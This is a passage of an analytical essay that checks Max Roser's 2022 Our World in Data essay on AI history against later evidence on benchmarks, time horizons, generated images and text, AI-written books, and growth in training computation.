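# Max Roser's 2022 essay on the history and future of AI, compared with what happened next

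## What the essay says and what it led readers to expect

Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) is an essay for general readers on how artificial intelligence (AI) developed and where it may be heading. Its author, Max Roser, is a German economist at the University of Oxford. He founded Our World in Data, a non-profit online publication that uses charts and long-run statistics to explain global problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. In the essay, he likewise presents decades of data on AI and bases his expectations on the direction and speed of the trends.

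The essay appeared on 6 December 2022, six days after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot soon grew faster than any technology product before it, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Roser does not mention ChatGPT. He had probably done most of the work already, since he gives the time of writing as November 2022 in a companion article on expert forecasts, Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023). The recent systems he discusses are OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's PaLM, a program that had learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The essay therefore records what someone who followed the trend data could expect just before AI became a mass product.

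### The three questions

Roser asks how we got here, where we are now and what is next.

Roser answers the first question with five exhibits. Two are timelines, one of computer technology since the first digital machines of the 1940s and one of notable AI systems. The earliest AI system he names is Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse that the American mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. It could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. The third is a chart of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems. In 2022 the chart covered five kinds of task, from handwriting recognition to language understanding, and compared the scores on each with a human baseline, the score that a sample of people got on the same test. Roser then moves from systems that recognise things to systems that produce them, with nine machine-made pictures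 from 2014 to 2022 and PaLM's explanations of six jokes.

None of these exhibits measures how well machines play games, although games supplied some of AI's best-known milestones. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) includes two of them: TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that played backgammon just below the level of the top players, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997. Roser's text names no game-playing program. Such programs can appear only in the timeline of AI systems or in the later chart of training computation, which shows how much arithmetic went into each program rather than how well it plays.

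The essay leaves out games, which Our World in Data covers elsewhere. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts the strength of chess machines. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, published nine days after the essay, Roser cites programs that beat people at Go, poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Chess would have been an easy illustration of what can happen once machines surpass human performance, because chess programs matched the best players in the late 1990s and then kept improving.

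Roser answers the second question with a list of everyday uses rather than a chart. He writes that AI often sets the price of a flight, monitors passengers at the airport and assists the pilot. It also helps determine who gets a loan, welfare or a job, and who is released from jail. Several governments have bought autonomous weapons, and some use AI for surveillance and oppression. Roser also lists programming help, translation, virtual assistants, self-driving cars (then "becoming a reality"), progress on hard scientific problems, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, on YouTube and in online shops. The list is good evidence that AI had spread widely by 2022, but it includes no figures, so it gives no baseline for measuring later growth.

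For the third question, Roser uses a chart of training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Using data collected by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, he reports that training computation doubled about every 20 months for the first six decades, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Since about 2010, it had doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies training computation by 64 and the later rate by about a million. Roser then reports a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who extended this kind of trend to estimate when the computation for training an AI system could match that of the human brain.

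### Human-level AI and transformative AI

Cotra's forecast concerns "transformative AI", a term the essay uses more loosely than Roser does elsewhere. In Our World in Data's companion essay, he distinguishes it from human-level AI, meaning a machine that can carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He defines transformative AI by its effect, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its particular abilities. Cotra has quantified that change as growth of the world economy by 20% to 30% a year. Roser thinks that human-level AI would certainly be transformative, but that transformative AI could arrive first, or without human-level AI ever following.

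The earlier essay blurs this distinction, because Roser explains in it that a system trained with as much computation as the brain would match the brain's capabilities, and he calls that system transformative AI. Someone who reads only that essay will take 2040 as a date for a machine equal to a person.

Human-level AI has no single definition either. In Our World in Data's article on timelines, Roser compares three surveys of experts. Katja Grace and colleagues asked in 2022 about unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second team's threshold was more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and a third's was 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The wording of the question greatly affects the forecasts. In an earlier round of the Grace survey, the average date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2061. A small group of respondents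 answered a logically similar question about the full automation of labour, and their average was 2138.

### Changes to the text since 2022

Roser says in a note on the current page that he made a few adjustments in October 2024 to improve the essay's grammar and layout. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022), a reprint from the month of publication, has the earlier wording, and one difference goes beyond grammar. The heading above the chart of test scores originally described the language and image recognition capabilities of AI systems as "now comparable to those of humans". The current heading is that these capabilities "have developed very rapidly".

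The new heading is more accurate, because the old one went further than the paragraphs beneath it, where Roser called performance outside the tests mixed. He kept the sentence saying that AI systems "are now beating humans in tests in all these domains". He changed "five different domains" to "different domains", presumably so that the text still fits if more tests are added to the chart. The forecasts are the same in both versions.

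The data on training computation have changed since the essay. *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) now separates the figures that developers reported from those that the research group Epoch AI estimated.

### Five expectations that later events can test

1. AI systems keep gaining on tests, while their results outside tests remain mixed. This is Roser's own judgement, and he states it as a fact about the present. Ten years earlier no machine could reliably recognise language or images at a human level; by 2022 machines outscored people in every domain he plotted. He never quite writes that the gains will continue, though it follows from his general view that the trends were not near their end. He is just as plain about the other half: in some real-world cases the same systems still did much worse than people, and he adds in an endnote that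 they can fail in surprising ways.

2. Machine-made images and text may go on improving. Roser leaves this open. He writes flatly that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts, and then allows that progress might slow down, might end, or might one day lead to a bestselling novel by an AI. He gives no date and no probability. The novel is still a handy test, since a bestseller list is easier to read than a benchmark, although someone would have to admit who wrote the book.

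3. The growth of training computation is not close to a limit. This is the firmest of Roser's own claims. He sees "no signs" of limits "anytime soon" and points to rising investment and to the six-month doubling time. In an endnote he qualifies the claim with a forecast from Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI, who expected growth to fall back to the pace of Moore's law at some point, most probably in the early 2030s. Text and endnote together make the sharpest test in the essay. A doubling time that stayed near six months through the 2020s would fit them, and a marked slowdown well before 2030 would not.

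4. There is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The estimate is Cotra's, and Roser reports it without adopting it. He does lend it weight, describing her study as perhaps the most widely discussed of its kind and adding that forecasters who reason differently reach "broadly similar conclusions". That is generous. By the figures in Our World in Data's article on timelines, the forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus also gave 2040, but for a system with a much smaller effect on the world. Of the 356 experts who answered Grace and colleagues in 2022, half gave a date before 2061, two decades after Cotra's. Her own central date had been 2050 until she revised it that year.

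5. AI's effect on society keeps growing. This is Roser's own claim, and he is confident about it: readers "should expect" the impact to increase as the technology becomes more powerful, and the most profound changes are still to come. The introduction to Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence*, the site's overview of the subject, contains the same expectation for the "following years and decades". In neither place is there a measure of impact or an estimate of its size.

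### Why the essay is hard to prove wrong

Only the third and fourth expectations include numbers about the future, and Roser takes those numbers from other people. His own claims are mostly about direction, and almost nothing short of stagnation would prove them wrong. His remark about limits is even harder to disprove. Taken literally, it describes the evidence available in December 2022, so it would still be true if growth had stalled in 2024. The sentence about the novel allows for both success and failure. Even the forecast for 2040 will be hard to judge, because it gives both outcomes equal odds.

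There is a case for not giving a date. Roser wanted to help the public form an opinion about AI, which does not require one, and he has doubts about experts who offer one. In Our World in Data's article on timelines, he recalls Wilbur Wright, who admitted telling his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, two years before they both flew. But a chart line that has climbed for most of a century, and more steeply of late, can lead readers to expect it to keep climbing, even if the author never says it will.

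Readers came away with firmer predictions than Roser had made. In their summary of the reprint, the World Economic Forum's editors wrote that by 2040 there "will likely be" a transformative system to match the human brain, and added "he predicts". The forecast was Cotra's, and she had given it even odds. The summary also presents Theseus as the first AI system, though Roser had called it only the first he mentions. The reprint omits the endnotes, which contained the warning about surprising failures, the expected return to slower growth and most of the uncertainty around Cotra's date. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, listed Roser and Cotra among the studies that "predict" AI at the level of the human brain within the next decades, though Roser had written that many experts saw "a real chance" of it.

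## The chart of test scores against human performance

Roser expects AI systems to keep gaining on tests while their results elsewhere stay mixed. He bases this on a single chart, which had five lines in 2022. The handwriting line comes from MNIST, which tests whether a machine can identify handwritten digits, and the speech line from Switchboard, which tests whether it can transcribe conversations. ImageNet tests image recognition with pictures to sort into categories, and SQuAD uses questions about Wikipedia passages to test reading comprehension. GLUE, for language understanding, combines several tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another.

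### One scale for five tests

These tests differ in difficulty and in scoring, so the chart needs a common scale. For each one, Roser sets the first AI result to −100 and the human baseline to zero. Every later result then has a position:

100 × (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The vertical bars mean that the gap counts as a positive number, so a system that outscores people always plots above zero.

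Suppose the first system scored 70 on a test and people scored 90. The gap is 20 points, so each point on the test moves the line by 5 units on the chart. If the first system had scored 50, the gap would be 40 points, and each point would move the line by 2.5 units.

| Score on the test | Position if the start was 70 | Position if the start was 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −100 | −100 |
| 85 | −25 | −12.5 |
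| 90 (people) | 0 | 0 |
| 92 | +10 | +5 |
| 100 (the maximum) | +50 | +25 |

With the lower start, the improvement from 85 to 92 covers 17.5 units instead of 35. The line climbs half as steeply, although the later systems and the people scored the same. The starting score is also partly accidental. In 2023, the AI company Contextual AI published an extended version of the chart that starts each line at the score of the best baseline system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If a benchmark's creators tried only weak systems, each later point of improvement looks smaller.

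How fast progress looks on the chart also depends on when testing began. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach the human level, while machines overtook people on newer tests within a few years. In an endnote, Roser warns against making too much of this contrast, because researchers could have begun testing language understanding much earlier, and its line would then rise more slowly.

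### A figure from a critique of benchmarks

The chart began as an illustration in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the flaws of benchmarks, where it showed how fast systems were overtaking people on popular tests. GLUE's creators had thought their benchmark was beyond the methods of the day, but systems overtook people on it in about a year. Kiela and colleagues denied that such results meant machines had acquired human-like language abilities. They argued that models that beat the human baseline still failed on simple examples and struggled in real use, partly because the tests contained accidental regularities that made them easier than they looked.

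A good deal of evidence suggested that high test scores overstated what language systems could do. Researchers had fooled question-answering systems by adding one relevant sentence to a passage, and text classifiers by changing a single character. The best systems scored above 90% on two standard collections of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. But when annotators wrote new problems intended to fool such systems, leading models scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds, where each problem had three possible answers.

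The paper introduced Dynabench, a platform that made this routine. People write examples to trip up a current model, other people check that the examples are fair, and the results help test and train the next model. In the initial data, 33% to 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors, depending on the task. Those rates are a poor guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the annotators were looking for the model's weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues wanted to measure the worst case because they thought it mattered more wherever people rely on a system for something critical.

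Roser took the figure as evidence of rapid progress. His caveats about failures outside tests agree with the paper, but he does not mention in his text that the figure came from a critique. Leading scientists and publications had also used it to show accelerating progress, as Kiela and three co-authors remarked in a 2023 post for Contextual AI, where they drew a new version themselves. Both readings can be right, because the gains on the tests were real but a score above the human baseline was still poor evidence of human-level ability.

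### Who the humans were

Where a line crosses zero depends only on the human score, and therefore on the people who took the test. The line's starting score and starting date have no effect on the crossing.

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had obtained such scores for SQuAD and for SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but on most of the tasks the systems answered the full test set while people answered only a sample. The smallest sample was for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the total. Workers on another task, ReCoRD, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The answer keys also contained mistakes. For example, the BoolQ key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your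 hair with shower gel, although the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

These faults affect the human scores in different ways. A random sample of 100 questions makes the human score imprecise without making it too low. People scored 89% on BoolQ, give or take about six points, and the best system led by only 3.4 points. Low pay and wrong answer keys probably did lower the human scores. When the key is wrong, a system can still match it by learning the habits of the people who wrote it, while a careful reader loses the mark. On the other hand, SuperGLUE's creators let five workers vote on each answer in the tasks they ran themselves, which should have produced a better score than a typical individual would get. Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that they could not show people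 to be better either.

The criticism of baselines still applies to any claim that a machine "beats humans" on a test, because the comparison depends on who those humans were, how hard they tried and how many questions they saw. Errors in answer keys have become more important, because once the best systems score close to 100%, a few errors can account for most of the difference between their scores.

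Later systems have made the paper's examples of machine weakness out of date. Tedeschi and colleagues cited mathematics as a field where people were far ahead, with people scoring 87% on a set of word problems and machines 54.2%. They also judged ChatGPT to be still far from human level. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

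### The chart after ChatGPT

By 2023 Kiela and his co-authors considered their own plot "hopelessly outdated". The new version added six tests on which developers were then comparing language models:

- SuperGLUE, on nuanced language understanding
- HellaSwag, on predicting how a described scene continues
- MMLU, on general knowledge across many subjects
- GSM8K, on school mathematics
- HumanEval, on writing short programs
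- BBH, on tasks chosen because earlier models had done worse than people

Most of these were already close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to be useful for comparing them. Only BBH still left systems much room to improve.

Our World in Data adopted the extended data in April 2024. The chart now covers twelve benchmarks, according to the page that documents its data, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. In December 2026 the data still ended in 2023, and the next update was due in January 2027. The chart therefore leaves out three years of progress, including every "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. New results on the same twelve tests would add little, though, because a line that has passed zero soon reaches the maximum score, as the last row of the table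 above illustrates.

### What measures progress now

Stanford University's annual AI Index still compares published scores with human baselines, test by test. Two other measures are designed to outlast any single test.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together, using the results of systems that have taken overlapping sets of tests. This lets Epoch add harder tests as systems near the maximum score on older ones. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch reported a record score of 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later.

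The index has no human baseline, which avoids the problems that Tedeschi and colleagues found but makes it hard to tell what a score of 174 means. A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led the index, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software benchmarks by 164 to 167. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has equal units like this, so a steady gain of 14 points a year may not be a steady improvement. The same objection applies to Roser's chart.

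METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in human working time, a unit that anyone can understand. It times skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI takes, since the AI usually works several times faster than a person. It also averages very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

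Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Roser reported, now works there. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already at about 12 hours by March. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. METR later warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

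METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites figures from The Information that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

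The speed of growth is better established than the horizons. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, so the horizons also depend on the choice of human baseline. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tried other treatments of the human data. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Equal proportional increases in task length do not add equal difficulty, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

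### Performance outside the tests

Roser's caveat has held up worst in mathematics. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. No person had solved the problem in eighty years, so it had no answer key or human baseline, and accidental regularities in a benchmark cannot explain the result.

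Others can check whether a proof is right, as they can with the answer to a test question. This matters for how AI systems learn, because in reinforcement learning developers reward a model for correct answers, and the method works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

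Epoch has since tested models on work of that kind, using tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning a research project, that require a model to gather the context and use the tools an employee would. Epoch judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

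*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November with six models, none of which met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are about level on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt. They had trouble picking out the key findings, and they favoured their own output over better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. The staff of a specialist research group are a more demanding standard than a crowdworker on $3.60 an hour, and many human applicants would presumably miss it too.

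METR's November update supports the same conclusion. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some critics think that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because his benchmark figures are extrapolations from Epoch's index rather than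 METR's own measurements, but a difference of that size would be hard to explain by the method alone. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what an experienced employee could.

Results outside tests are also improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but still fell short of the paid professional on most projects.

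## Generated images and text, and how widely they are used

After the chart of test scores, Roser shows samples of what AI systems produce. These have no scores, so readers have to judge them by eye. He begins with nine pictures, one for each year from 2014 to 2022, and an endnote in the Our World in Data essay names the research behind each.

| Year | System | Developers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
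| 2014 | The original GAN | Ian Goodfellow and colleagues | GAN |
| 2015 | Deep convolutional GAN | Radford, Metz and Chintala | GAN |
| 2016 | Coupled GAN | Liu and Tuzel | GAN |
| 2017 | Progressive GAN | Karras and colleagues | GAN |
| 2018 | StyleGAN | NVIDIA | GAN |
| 2019 | StyleGAN2 | NVIDIA | GAN |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion model | Ho, Jain and Abbeel | Diffusion |
| 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Piece-by-piece prediction |
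| 2022 | Imagen | Google | Diffusion |

The pictures become more realistic and more varied. The first shows a pixelated grey face, but by 2017 the faces are, in Roser's judgement, hard to tell from photographs. The early systems made mostly faces, while the latest ones could draw almost anything a user described. The last picture shows a Pomeranian in a crown on a king's throne, with two tiger soldiers beside it.

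### How the systems make pictures

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. If the generator became perfect, the discriminator could only guess, giving every picture a probability of one half. GANs can produce very realistic pictures, but they are hard to train and work only for the kind of picture they were trained on. This helps explain why the early pictures in the series are all faces.

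A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers take a real picture and mix it with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a runs from almost 1, where the picture is nearly intact, to almost 0, where nearly everything is noise. The network has to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes it gradually over many steps. In a text-to-image system, the network also receives a numerical summary of the prompt, which steers each step towards a picture that fits the words. Because such a system has learned from captioned pictures of nearly everything, it can combine things that nobody has photographed together.

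The first DALL-E used neither method. It built up a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds up a sentence.

### Can people still tell the difference?

Researchers have since given people the discriminator's task of telling real images from generated ones. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 photographs of the kind that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of spoiled food or a dented car. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators made a picture from every description. The researchers did not select the better results. Each of 136 people without forensic training then judged ten real and ten generated pictures.

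They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the few "unsure" answers. Their accuracy depended heavily on the generator. They recognised 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as generated, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues call the second result indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates people's ability to tell Google's pictures from real ones, because they judged a smaller share of the real photographs, 35.8%, to be generated.

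Other studies found very different scores, largely because they used different pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), people scored 54% on images from the generator Midjourney that were chosen for their difficulty. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people scored 85% on portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, a later version of the system behind Roser's last picture. Many said they looked for unnatural textures or a painted look.

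A Microsoft quiz provides some evidence against steady progress in realism. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from August 2024, of which 62% were correct. Faces made by GANs, an older method, fooled players more than half the time, while pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney were easier to spot. Roca and colleagues suggest that GANs imitate the amateur snapshots they were trained on, whereas developers tune newer systems to produce a polished, studio-like look. They warn that their selection of images does not allow a fair comparison between generators. Still, the result supports Roser's remark about the faces of 2017, and it suggests that the later pictures in his series show progress in the range of subjects more than in realism.

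Roser's series includes no video, which has since become nearly as hard to judge as still images. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People classified 62.5% correctly, close to the 62% or so they had expected on average, although they tended to overrate themselves compared with others. In a smaller test, reported in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers identified as AI-generated only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from text alone. However, there were only six of these clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts.

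### Six jokes and what they prove

As an example of generated text, Roser shows PaLM's explanations of six jokes. He was most impressed by its explanation of an anti-joke, which is meant to confuse the listener.

The examples come from Google. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that the system could explain new jokes not found on the web. In their example, a whale joins Google's chip team and teaches it to communicate between two pods. "Pod" can mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's chips. According to *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, a newsletter from the time by the researcher Ruder, each prompt contained two other jokes with explanations. PaLM then had to explain a new joke in the same way.

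Using new jokes was sensible, because PaLM could not simply repeat an explanation it had seen. But Google presented the results as highlights, which cannot show how often a system succeeds. If a system explained only one joke in ten correctly, a team that tried sixty jokes could expect to get six good explanations to print. Even six successes on six randomly chosen jokes would prove little, since a system that is right 61% of the time would explain all six correctly about one time in twenty. In the same announcement, Google reported that PaLM solved 58% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which means it failed on 42%. Ruder was also impressed by the jokes, but called such evidence anecdotal and asked for better benchmarks.

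Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Pun Unintended*. They took 200 puns and spoiled each one in four ways. For example, in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They then asked seven language models whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement and 59% in its best category. On ordinary sentences without puns, the models were right about 80% of the time or more. They seem to have recognised the form of a pun without checking whether it still worked. PaLM's success with one anti-joke was therefore a poor guide to how reliably even later models would notice that a joke was missing.

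The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the spoiled sentences may be accidental puns. *I See What You Did There* (2026) reports that newer models had similar trouble with puns that combine pictures and words. When asked to detect puns, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly rejected fewer than 38% of the examples that contained none. When they were also asked to explain the pun, GPT-5.1 rejected more than 75%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected only 35%. For GPT-5.1, at least, much of the problem was a tendency to answer yes, which a different question could reduce.

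*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) found that models explained traditional puns better than jokes about current events, where they often missed the reference. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Books and the bestseller question

Roser's most concrete claim about AI's limits in 2022 was that it could not yet produce long, coherent texts. Length is no longer a limit. A few simple prompts can now produce a novel-length work, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that one man has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale at Amazon and tries to add ten a week.

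It is harder to establish whether such books are coherent. The number of titles does not measure coherence, and sales are a weak guide to it. In a proper test, readers would rate whole novels by people and by AI without knowing which were which. Such studies are difficult to run because few volunteers will read several complete novels, and the quality of full-length AI fiction remains uncertain.

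On the prediction site Manifold, users bet on whether a book credited to an AI would become a *New York Times* bestseller by the end of 2025. To count, the book had to be seriously claimed to be written by an AI and reach the top five in one of the newspaper's categories. The question resolved to "no".

The record for 2026 is less clear, because authors and publishers have good reasons to deny using AI. In March the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, over claims that AI had written much of it. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* describes this as apparently the first such case at a major publisher. The author denies using AI and says a hired editor did, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026).

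*The Atlantic* later raised similar suspicions about *Daggermouth*, a romance that did become a bestseller. Bransford (2026), who writes about publishing, called the article "deeply irresponsible" because it relied on detection tools that are often wrong. The suspicions are unproven, so *Daggermouth* cannot count as an AI-written bestseller.

Roser asked about a novel written by an AI. No confirmed case meets that description, though AI has come closer if only sales count. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions a book with substantial AI text that sold more than 80,000 copies in a year, for $643,000. But such a book can still have a human author, and this one may not have been a novel.

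### Use and demand

Roser also expected AI's effect on society to keep growing. The broadest measure of use starts too late to test this from 2022. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) presents Microsoft estimates from the first half of 2025 to March 2026. Microsoft observes visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows computers, and scales the numbers up to whole countries. A single visit in the period counts as much as daily use, so the estimates can show how far the tools have spread but give little indication of how much people rely on them.

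A National Bureau of Economic Research study, cited by The Week, found AI-generated text in 23% of books published in 2023 and sold on Amazon, and in about half of those published in 2025. The number of new books in the United States rose 33% in 2025, to more than 4 million, mostly because of self-publishing.

Readership has not grown as fast as this output. One writer used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in a year, which reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of 250 each. Technical quality does not guarantee a market for video either. OpenAI decided to shut down Sora in March 2026, months after Sora 2 had supplied clips for Xue and colleagues' test. *Beware the anti-A.I. stampede (This week in books)* (Bransford, 2026) reports that the decision cost OpenAI a $1 billion partnership with Disney.

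Roser wrote in 2022 that AI systems were increasingly "creating the media we consume", but in music, too, they now create far more than people consume. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. They account for only a small share of streams, and many of those streams are fraudulent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the lack of interest, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and any new track competes with decades of older music. Even so, few people seem to be choosing to listen to AI tracks.

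## The growth of training computation and the forecast for 2040

To assess the future of AI, Roser looks at what goes into AI systems. The essay's largest chart plots each system by its date and the computation used to train it. The growth rates he reports come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to early 2022.

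The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step upwards multiplies the computation by the same factor. Anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line, and faster doubling makes the line steeper. On an ordinary axis, the newest systems would be so far above the rest that decades of earlier ones would appear as a flat line along the bottom.

Where developers had not published a figure, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from the operations the model performs or from the chips and hours used. They expect most estimates to be right within a factor of two, which is a small error on a chart that spans about twenty powers of ten. The choice of systems is less reliable, because although more than 1,000 citations or historical importance could qualify a system, the team relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

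### The trend that Roser left out

Sevilla and colleagues found three trends in training computation, and Roser reports two of them. Computation doubled every 20 months before 2010, an estimate based on only 19 systems, and every six months after that. The third trend, which Roser leaves out, covers a separate group of very large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, whose computation doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

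They were cautious about this third trend because they had first picked out the large models by eye, the group had fewer than twenty models, and the apparent slowdown "might be the result of noise". If the slowdown was real, they thought the causes might include the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies had kept secret.

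Roser's readers would still have benefited from knowing about the ten-month doubling time for the largest models, because those models are most likely to advance the field. Over ten years, doubling every ten months multiplies computation by about 4,000, compared with about a million for doubling every six months. Earlier studies had disagreed even more, with one finding a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and another finding more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

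### Testing the projection

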